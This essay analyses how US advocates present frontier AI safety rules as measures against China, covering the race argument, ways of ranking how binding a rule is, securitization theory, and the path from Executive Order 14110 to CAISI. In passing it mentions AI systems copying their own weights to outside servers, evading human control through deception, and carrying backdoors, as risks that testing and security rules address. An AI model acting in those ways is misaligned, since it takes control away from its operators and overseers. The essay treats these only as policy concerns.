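# Presenting frontier AI safety rules as measures to win the competition with China

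## The strategy and how to judge whether a rule binds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the leading ones, and Chinese companies are not far behind. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some legislators have pressed the US government to require these developers to take precautions, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release (pre-deployment testing) or guarding it against theft. They worry about dangers ranging from help with biological weapons and cyberattacks to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it.

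In Washington, advocates of binding rules on US AI developers most often meet the race argument, the objection that such rules would let China take the lead. Some advocates dispute it. Others work within it by "reframing", which here means presenting measures first proposed for safety as measures that protect national security or the US lead over China. Readers can judge from the record whether reframing works by checking whether developers now have legal duties because of it, and comparing any such duties with what the advocates first wanted.

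### The race argument

In *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, a guide for newspaper readers, Phillips (2026) names the race argument as the main one against regulation. Politicians mostly give it as a slogan about winning. The columnist Thiessen (2026) makes a stronger case in *The AI danger that matters most?* by comparing AI with nuclear missiles. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster. But on this view, each generation of AI models helps build the next, so the leader improves faster and the gap widens. Thiessen takes the point from Chris Brose, who thinks a country that falls behind might never catch up. Brose is president of Anduril, which builds AI-driven defense systems and so has a stake in the matter.

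Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Leadership in AI brings a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. China is close enough that a modest delay could cost the United States its lead.
3. Rules slow the American companies that must obey them and leave Chinese companies free.
4. A country that loses the lead cannot regain it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose a rule raises the chance of losing the lead by *p* and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *q*, and that these outcomes would do harm *L* and *C* respectively. Leaving ordinary expenses aside, the rule is worth having if *qC* is greater than *pL*. If a lost lead can never be regained, *L* is enormous, and even a tiny *p* can seem reason enough to reject any rule. But a catastrophe might be permanent too, in which case *C* is just as enormous and the comparison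 depends on *p* and *q*. The value of *p* varies a great deal between rules. It would probably be large for a cap on the size of models, but might be zero or negative for a duty to guard the servers.

Critics have mostly disputed the third premise. An unsigned news summary, *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), relays the claim that Chinese developers depend on distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. It cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who attributes this dependence to China's limited computing power, about a tenth of the American total by one estimate. On this view, the United States is a speedboat and China a water skier who slows when the boat does. But a skier behind a slowing boat keeps gliding for a while and draws closer, and the race argument is about the distance between them. The summary's other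 point, that Beijing has regulated AI since 2021 and has lately called for more oversight, counts more heavily against the idea that Chinese companies are free of rules, though it leaves open how strict those rules are for the most capable models.

This argument counts for more in Washington than a complaint about cost, because legislators know how to deal with cost. They can exempt small firms, phase a rule in or subsidize compliance, and they expect companies to exaggerate. These responses don't address a warning that the country will lose to a rival, and a member who votes for the rule anyway risks being blamed for a national defeat. The race argument also lets opponents of the rule say they are protecting national security. According to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails" but called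 losing the edge over China "a national security threat". The argument appeals to both parties. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a June 2026 hearing at which both Republicans and Democrats backed keeping the American lead.

The competition argument can delay even voluntary measures. On May 21, 2026, President Trump declined to sign a draft order on frontier models because, Fortune (2026) reported, he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Twelve days later he signed a version that made testing voluntary. The episode is good evidence that the argument can delay a measure. It was unclear at the time how much the two texts differed, so the episode is poor evidence that the argument changed this order.

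### What reframing does

One example is a rule that developers must secure their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. An advocate can defend the rule as a way to prevent a catastrophe, because a thief could strip out the safeguards and use the model to design a pathogen, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. The advocate can also defend it as a way to keep the model from Beijing. In the arithmetic above, this second defense makes *p* negative because the rule now protects the lead, so anyone who accepts the race argument has a reason to vote for it.

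Official language already allows for this. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, makes it US policy to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries".

The two defenses support only some of the same protections. Someone worried about catastrophe wants protection against every thief, including criminals and disgruntled employees, and against a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. Someone worried about Beijing may see no reason to pay for more than protection against Chinese intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift of this kind in federal policy, from AI safety (such as aligning systems with human values) to AI security (such as protecting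 them from outside attack).

Three measures lend themselves especially well to reframing.

**Weight security** means protecting the weights of frontier models, physically and digitally, well enough to resist capable thieves. It does not apply to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

In **national-security testing**, government experts check whether a model can, for example, find software flaws or help make weapons. These tests only provide information, so a separate rule has to determine what happens if the result is bad.

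Under **synthesis screening**, companies that make custom DNA or RNA check each order and customer for dangerous uses. The duty falls on these companies, so AI developers have little reason to fight it.

Four bodies matter most:

- Congress writes the statutes, and often attaches smaller provisions to the yearly defense and intelligence authorization acts, which nearly always pass.
- The White House issues executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke.
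- The Commerce Department contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency with no general power to regulate, and within NIST the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the defense of sensitive government networks, decides under Order 14409 which models pass a classified threshold of cyber ability and so become "covered frontier models".

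Safety advocates have shown some willingness to work with such an agenda. Some gave qualified support to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Just Security, an online journal of national security law. But critics can still argue that a measure presented as protecting national security will help China win the race. When the administration pressed OpenAI in June 2026 to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to government-vetted partners, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory.

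### From promise to duty

A binding rule is a legal duty that a developer cannot decline and that carries a consequence if broken. Most of what Washington has produced falls short of that to varying degrees, so it helps to rank measures by how close they come to binding.

A **voluntary commitment** is the least binding kind of rule. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on controls and auditing that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In December the signatories agreed to deadlines, including December 31 for hiring an outside auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that misses a deadline breaks no law, though it risks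 embarrassment and the displeasure of the White House.

A **procurement condition** uses the government's buying power to influence developers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists one from July 2025, an order to keep federal agencies from using AI models with "ideological biases or social agendas". A developer can avoid the condition by giving up federal business, so its force depends on how much that business is worth to the developer.

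A **funding condition** is a term the government attaches to money it provides. For example, it could bar scientists with federal grants from buying DNA from companies that do not screen their orders. Conditions need not apply to companies. According to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025), an order of December 11, 2025 ties some federal funding to the AI laws that states pass. This puts pressure on states that regulate AI. The law firm DWT (2025) describes the order's purpose as making sure that the United States wins the AI race.

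A **statutory duty with penalties** ranks highest, and it alone meets the definition of a binding rule. California has one in SB 53, its 2025 frontier AI law, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. Much still depends on how officials carry out the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that California's choices in doing so will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Creating such a duty at the federal level would fall to Congress, because no agency now has the authority to license models and the Supreme Court expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power that large.

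The ladder sorts measures by legal form, but the pressure on developers does not always match that form. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the testing framework under Order 14409 "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also speaks of de facto licensing, and adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers because the government has not published it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts a blunter intervention, in which the US government caused two of the most capable American models to be offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. That intervention was not voluntary, but it applied to particular models and created no standing duty that other developers could read in advance and plan for.

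### Six questions for any measure

A measure's place on the ladder leaves out most of what one would want to know about it. The six remaining questions are who must comply, what they must do, which dangers the rule covers, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how easily the rule can be withdrawn.

Here is an invented rule to try them on. A federal statute requires any company that spends more than $1 billion training a model to give CAISI access to it for 30 days before release. CAISI tests whether the model can help an attacker break into computer networks. A company that skips the test pays $10 million for each day the model is on sale. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend the statute for a year if it harms American competitiveness.

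| Question | Answer under the invented rule | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Companies that spend over $1 billion on training a model | A company that distills a stronger model cheaply stays under the limit |
| What must they do? | Give CAISI access for 30 days before release | They may release the model whatever the test shows, and may use it internally without a test |
| Which dangers are covered? | Attacks on computer networks | Biological weapons and loss of control fall outside |
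| Who checks? | CAISI | The test is only as good as CAISI's staff and budget |
| What follows a breach? | A fine of $10 million a day | A rich company in a hurry may decide to pay |
| How easily can the rule be withdrawn? | The Secretary can suspend it for a year; repeal takes an act of Congress | The race argument is written into the grounds for suspension |

This rule binds because a company over the limit cannot decline the test and is fined for skipping it. But a developer could comply in full, learn on day 30 that its model is very good at breaking into computer networks, and start selling it on day 31. A larger fine would not prevent that. Congress would have had to change the answer to the second question by adding a duty to withhold a model that fails.

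### No rule, or a smaller one

People who say that reframing "failed" may mean that it produced no binding rule, because the bill died or the measure came out as a request. They may also mean that it produced a rule covering fewer companies or fewer dangers than the original proposal. The invented statute would succeed by the first test but fall short by the second if the original proposal also covered biological weapons and loss of control. Order 14409 fails both tests, since it makes testing voluntary and defines the models it covers by their cyber abilities alone.

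Whether a rule counts as diluted can depend on what it is compared with. An earlier draft or a repealed predecessor is easy to use because the text exists. It is harder to know what Congress would have passed without the China argument, and the answer may be nothing. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) found Congress divided and inactive in September 2026 and thought major safety legislation unlikely before a serious incident. If the alternative was no legislation, a narrow binding rule is a gain. It becomes a loss if it uses up the political will for a broader rule, or if it comes with preemption, which displaces state laws on the same subject, and so removes stricter state duties.

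In the opposite case, the duties are broad but have no force yet. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and most provisions of the one they judge strongest would take effect only 18 months after passage.

### Chronology, October 2023 to December 2026

- **October 30, 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
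- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give NIST access to major new models before and after release.
- **January 20, 2025:** President Trump rescinds Order 14110 on his first day back in office.
- **June and July 2025:** The Commerce Department turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, and the White House publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **September 29, 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53.
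- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs an order against state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** Trump signs Order 14409. Within days the government bars foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center (2026) calls chaotic.
- **August 2026:** The administration completes the voluntary testing framework and, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports, keeps it from the public.
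- **September 29, 2026:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House accord.
- **December 2026:** The signatories accept deadlines for auditors and internal controls, while three bills with power to block models await action in Congress.

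## Theory: why a security argument could win binding rules or narrow them

### The advocates' case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read early case for a safety measure as a way to stay ahead of China. *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argues for securing model weights because of both rivalry with Beijing and the danger of catastrophe. He adds that a data center disconnected from outside networks is a better place to hold a model that might act against its operators.

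Aschenbrenner also explains why companies don't take these steps on their own. Security that slows research by 10% hurts a company if its rivals skip it, although the country would gain if every company accepted the delay. That points to a legal duty, because companies could break a voluntary pledge. His other argument is that American developers could take their time over safety at the most dangerous stage if they led by one or two years, but not if they led by one or two months.

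Anthropic has since based policy proposals on this second argument. Its paper *2028* (2026) warns that in a close race companies would skip prudent testing and governments would hesitate to pass rules. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But the paper asks for tighter controls on chip exports, action against distillation, and promotion of American AI abroad. These three measures would help Anthropic against Chinese competitors without requiring American developers to take any safety precautions. The paper doesn't specify how large the lead must be before developers start using it for safety.

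Other advocates argue that safety rules cost too little to matter. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the testing current bills require would cost a large company about $25 million, while training a next-generation model would cost at least $25 billion. People at AI companies told the blogger that staff time and delay bring the figure closer to 1% of training costs. The post adds another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. If American companies have ten times China's computing power, a 2% cost leaves them with the equivalent of 9.8 times. By comparison, the post estimates that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in new computing power from at least tenfold to about twofold.

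These estimates are rough, and they measure delay in money. Waiting a month before release costs a rich company little money but could use up much of a lead that Anthropic puts at "at least several months". The post is more persuasive on its other point, that some safety rules help the United States stay ahead. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to report how they secure unreleased weights.

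### The critics' case

Some critics doubt that there is a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that "US-associated actors" have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. One of his co-authors gives evidence in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main AI strategy, AI+, is about spreading applications through the economy and never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Beijing also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the related argument that the race to AGI is mostly among American companies. If so, a rule could bind all of them equally without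 any of them losing its place.

Published plans are weak evidence of a government's intentions, though, and the heads of several Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. The reframing only requires legislators to believe in a race, whether or not one exists. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that it is "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to something gets it done.

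Opponents of rules can use this argument too. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win "Regulation Sacrifice". Like the race argument, this belief assumes that a lead lasts, but Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, describe one way a lead can shrink. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about its methods. DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later, because o1 had shown that the approach worked.

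This evidence counts against the reframing as well as the race argument. If Chinese developers can catch up by watching what works, protecting model weights preserves less of the lead, and a legislator who cares only about China has less reason to support it. Anthropic would answer that Chinese companies depend on smuggled chips, foreign data centers and distillation, all of which governments can restrict. Nobody knows how much of the lead those restrictions would restore, because no government has yet closed those channels.

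Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are more concerned with who decides how safe is safe enough. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer on the Manhattan Project who later pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should estimate a risk and society's representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no such agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety organizations of citing an arms race to justify setting their own limits, and of loosening engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". If they are right, Congress could pass a law that requires testing and still achieve very little, because the developers would have decided what counts as a test.

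The United States worked out its nuclear safety thresholds during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out strict standards.

Making a security argument in Washington today also risks leading policymakers to neglect safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) warns that people who treat safety and security as one thing tend to neglect one of them. Its example is a technical paper that neglected security instead, using the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

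### Securitization theory

Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so as to justify exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They study how an issue comes to count as a security issue, and leave aside how dangerous it really is. The process has four steps:

1. A speaker with some authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object", usually the nation.
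2. The speaker argues that ordinary politics is too slow and asks for exceptional measures.
3. An audience, perhaps legislators or the public, accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the speaker has only made a "securitizing move".
4. If the audience accepts, the government can break rules it would normally follow, for example by acting in secret or without the usual votes.

The theory therefore predicts fast executive action, secrecy and little debate. Buzan and his co-authors mostly thought this was bad and preferred issues to return to ordinary politics.

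American policy in 2026 fits the prediction fairly well. Trump signed Order 14409 without a vote in Congress, the administration has kept the testing framework secret, and in June the government kept two leading models offline for 18 days. The order's voluntary testing fits badly, since a government that fears for the nation's survival doesn't usually make its precautions optional.

A likely reason is that the same audience hears warnings about two threats. The exceptional measure against a dangerous model is control over developers, whereas the exceptional measure against falling behind China is to remove whatever slows developers down or to spend heavily on speeding them up. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) cites a 2024 proposal of the second kind, in which a congressional advisory commission on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense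 Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. An advocate of binding rules may well persuade Congress that AI is a matter of national survival, only to find that Congress is worried about falling behind China rather than about dangerous models.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to making the nation the referent object instead of humanity. It cites the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to deal with several existential threats in the twentieth century because they put the nation's survival ahead of humanity's. The essay adds that Aschenbrenner's story helps create the dangerous world it describes. A review by He and Heeks of writing on an "AI cold war" also traces that story largely to securitization, and reports the complaint that it serves technology firms and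 defense contractors. A defender of the reframing could reply that Congress answers to American voters, and that an appeal to humanity has no comparable constituency there.

The theory gives little reason to expect binding rules. Exceptional measures depend on the executive's view of an emergency, and the executive can drop them when that view changes. If the theory is right, developers should face a good deal of pressure but not much standing law. A duty that passed through committees and floor votes as part of a defense authorization act would be evidence against the theory.

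### Coalitions with mixed motives

A statute can win votes from people who want it for different reasons, because they only have to agree on its text. In the standard example, which the economist Bruce Yandle gave in 1983, Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they sold more when the stores were closed.

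Safety advocates have looked for allies in the same way. Leicht recalls in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that in 2023 they talked about national security to conservatives and about the power of big technology companies to liberals. This was easier then because few politicians had views on AI. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, written near the end of Biden's term, advised advocates to change their framing because national security was likely to dominate any regulation over the next four years.

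Chip export controls show how much such a coalition can achieve. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. According to Transformer, the officials behind them included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and the administration's later policy combined rivalry with China and concern about who would reach AGI first. The controls are binding, and federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. But they apply to chip sellers and impose no duties on American AI developers.

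The coalition weakened under Trump, when several officials rejected the idea that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, held that America wins if the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. He was as keen to beat China as the people who wrote the chip controls, but he defined winning differently, and that was enough for safety advocates to lose an ally.

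A coalition can also break up when one member finds an easier way to get what it wants. A senator who worries only about Chinese spies might settle for better counterintelligence at AI companies and lose interest in a bill that also covers models escaping human control. Better relations with Beijing could have the same effect.

Opponents can also attack the motive behind a security argument. In May 2026 an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, accused Anthropic of using national security to justify rules that would entrench its market position. It described a strict domestic safety regime as the company's "core bet", although the policy requests in Anthropic's paper do not include one.

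### Sorting measures by their effect on speed

Since the race argument is about time, it should hit some measures harder than others.

| Effect | Measures | What a legislator worried about China gains |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the lead | Weight security, action against distillation, chip export controls, location tracking for chips | China finds it harder to copy American models or build its own |
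| Roughly neutral | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection, synthesis screening | Little, except some protection against biological attack |
| Costs time | Waiting periods before release, licensing, caps on model size | Nothing, unless the model itself endangers the country |

The table's categories can overlap. Aschenbrenner's security program, for example, both slows development and protects the lead. If an American company is 12 months ahead, a 10% slowdown for a year shortens its lead by about 1.2 months, while theft of the weights erases all 12. On these assumptions, the program saves more of the lead than it uses up, on average, if it cuts the chance of theft that year by more than 10 percentage points. If the company is only four months ahead, that threshold rises to 30 points. So the closer China gets, the harder it becomes to justify slow and thorough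 security by the lead alone.

Testing before release is also hard to classify. Tech Policy Press' *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* points out that security agencies can get models privately before the public does, so testing public products need not delay military use. It would still delay sales. Whether testing "costs time" therefore depends on whether the lead in question is military or commercial. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that public trust and wide deployment matter more than speed, which would move still more measures up the table.

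So far, the only general rules to survive the reframing are those in the first two rows, but emergency decisions about particular models have gone further. Anthropic's requests all belong in the first row, and Order 14409 left testing voluntary. In June 2026, however, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, which caused delay, as did the removal of two models from service. There is still no standing federal duty to wait, and the pending bills that would let the government block dangerous models would test whether a general rule of that kind can pass.

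In principle, the race argument doesn't count against measures in the middle row, but legislators worried about China have no strong reason to spend effort on them. Opponents can also get them treated as bottom-row measures simply by asserting that they cause delay. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, has warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and let China surge ahead, without distinguishing laws that impose a wait from laws that require a report. Arbel and Tokson think the race frame encourages this because it replaces the ordinary weighing of costs and benefits. Once winning is an absolute requirement, a one-day delay looks as unacceptable as a one-year delay.

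### When a narrow law is a net loss: an invented example

A narrow law does net harm only if it reduces a broader law's chances by enough to outweigh the narrow law's benefits. An example with invented numbers shows how large that reduction must be, though nobody has measured the real numbers.

A narrow law covers 35% of the danger, and 60% of developers comply. Its value is 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21, where 1 would mean removing all the danger. A broad law covers 90% at 80% compliance, so it is worth 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Let *b* be the chance that the broad law passes if Congress does nothing now, and *d* the amount by which the narrow law cuts that chance. If the values of the two laws simply add up, then:

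- Without the narrow law, the expected value is 0.72*b*.
- With it, the expected value is 0.21 + 0.72(*b* − *d*).

The narrow law is a net loss only if 0.72*d* exceeds 0.21, which requires *d* to be more than about 29 percentage points. If the narrow measure is voluntary and only 20% comply, it is worth 0.07 and the threshold drops to about 10 points.

Since *d* cannot be larger than *b*, a narrow law can't be a net loss here if the broad law started with less than a 29% chance. Anyone who thinks Congress is very unlikely to pass a broad law should therefore take the narrow one. A voluntary measure, however, could be a net loss once the broad law's chance is above about 10%.

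The narrow law looks worse if the two laws overlap. The calculations above count both laws in full even if both pass. If the narrow law instead adds nothing once the broad one is in force, the break-even point becomes 0.21(1 − *b*) ÷ 0.51. That is about 21 points instead of 29 for a broad law with an even chance of passing, and about 5 points for the voluntary version.

The model leaves out some possible advantages of the narrow law. The narrow law might take effect years before the broad one, so its benefits would start sooner. It might also make the broad law more likely, for instance by funding testers whom Congress later trusts with more power, in which case *d* is negative. Preemption weakens the case for the narrow law, which must make up for the state rules it displaces before it produces a net benefit.

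### Does talk of winning make agreement with China harder?

Some dangers, such as a runaway model or a new pathogen, would cross borders, so safety advocates may eventually want an agreement with Beijing. Critics think presenting safety rules as a way to beat China undermines that aim. Arbel and Tokson describe a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive investment looks like aggression to the other and prompts more investment. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, add that if Chinese leaders come to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, they may cut corners on safety or do something worse. They say this did not yet seem to be Beijing's view.

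There is little direct evidence. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, reported secondhand, but it comes from the Chinese side and concerns the mechanism the critics describe. American advocates of cooperation can face political attacks too. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

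Yet official contact continued despite the rhetoric. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to Sanders by writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. About a week after the panel, according to Transformer, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were weighing official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead. That is far from an agreement, but it is evidence against the strong claim that rhetoric about winning rules out diplomacy. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (January 2025) had already treated engagement as compatible with holding back technology.

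Anthropic answers the objection by arguing that talks go best when the United States is far ahead, but it gives no examples. The Cold War, which Brundage and Werner take as a model, offers mixed support at best, because Washington and Moscow first agreed to limit strategic missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

A security framing could also leave American and Chinese officials talking about different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that Chinese AI governance ties security to social stability, control of information and technological self-reliance. If American officials proposed an agreement on "AI security", they might mean preventing cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, while their Chinese counterparts might take it to include censorship.

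The effect probably depends on the measure as well as the rhetoric. Export controls hurt China directly, and Beijing can hardly find them reassuring. Guards on an American data center or checks on American DNA orders take nothing from China that it could openly complain of losing. Location tracking for chips appeals to China hawks because it exposes smuggling, but the same tracking could help verify a deal between the two countries. Brundage and Werner expect that any deal would need each side to verify the other's promises, probably by tracking computing power.

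## Official texts: what changed from the 2023 order to the 2025 Action Plan

### Executive Order 14110 and its repeal

President Biden made safety the first of eight principles in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, but he used a defense law, the Defense Production Act, to place duties on AI developers. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing a powerful model or intended to. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, describes the Act as a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure the nation's defense.

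The reports had to cover:

- current and planned training of such models, and how the company protected that training from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what the company had done in response
- any large computing cluster, with its location and total power (this applied to anyone who owned one, not just AI developers)

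Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

In the 2023 order, Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that was good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. He gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. The third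 example is a form of loss of control, so a rule based on national defense can also cover that danger.

The duties in section 4.2 were limited to reporting. A company whose model could help someone make a pathogen had to tell the government, but the section did not stop it from releasing the model. Until NIST issued guidance on red-team testing, companies only had to share the results of tests they had chosen to run. The section set no penalty, so the government would have had to look for one in the Defense Production Act.

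Foreign rivals were already a concern in the 2023 order. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. But he also wanted to promote safety principles with other countries, "including our competitors".

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, through section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to the US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile. His administration gave a reason six months later in its AI Action Plan, which is available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan says Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" fairly describes the order's duty to file reports, but by using the word the administration also admitted that the regime was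 not yet in place.

The repeal came months before the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute or published its plan, so the new security language did not cause the repeal. But the later documents could have given developers a new duty to replace the repealed one.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within days of Biden's order, to help carry it out. The Institute was to lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", especially evaluating the most advanced models (Department of Commerce, 2023). It was also to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, set standards for authenticating AI-generated content, provide testing environments for researchers, and work with similar institutes in allied countries. The announcement gave it no power to require companies to submit models. According to the Department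 of Commerce, a core principle of the Institute's 2024 strategic vision was that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety".

National security soon became a large part of the AI Safety Institute's work. On October 24, 2024, two months after OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give NIST access to their models, Biden signed a memorandum on AI and national security. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), makes the Institute the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing before and after release. The Institute was to assess risks including cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and, where appropriate, risks to civil rights.

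The memorandum gave the Institute 180 days to test at least two frontier models before their release, if companies cooperated. Testers were to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. If a model posed a significant danger to the public, the Institute could share its findings with the developer and recommend precautions. According to a White House fact sheet, the memorandum also made it easier for the Institute to work with the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense and Energy.

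Biden defended this testing partly as a way of "preserving United States AI leadership". So the government had begun to present safety work as helping to maintain the American lead before Trump returned to office.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that the Institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Two sentences later, he promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory".

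Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI remained part of NIST and the industry's main contact in government, and it still depended on voluntary agreements. It would still test for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks and coordinate with the defense and intelligence agencies. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is more accurate than Lutnick's rhetoric or the new name would suggest, because the Institute had already been given national-security testing in 2024.

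Lutnick also added work concerning other countries. CAISI would assess adversaries' AI systems, including how widely people used them and whether they contained backdoors, and would track the state of international competition. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and try to ensure that the United States dominated international AI standards. Opposing foreign rules can conflict with testing, because if CAISI finds that an American model is dangerous, it gives foreign governments an argument for the rules it is supposed to resist.

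Lutnick dropped earlier references to civil rights, the authentication of AI-generated content, cooperation with allied institutes and testing before release. The most important omission for safety is system autonomy. CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as" cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. That list isn't exhaustive, but loss of control is hard to demonstrate before it happens, so the word "demonstrable" makes it less likely to be covered. Lutnick asked CAISI to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' systems. Under the 2024 memorandum, the Institute was supposed to look for malicious behavior in American models as well.

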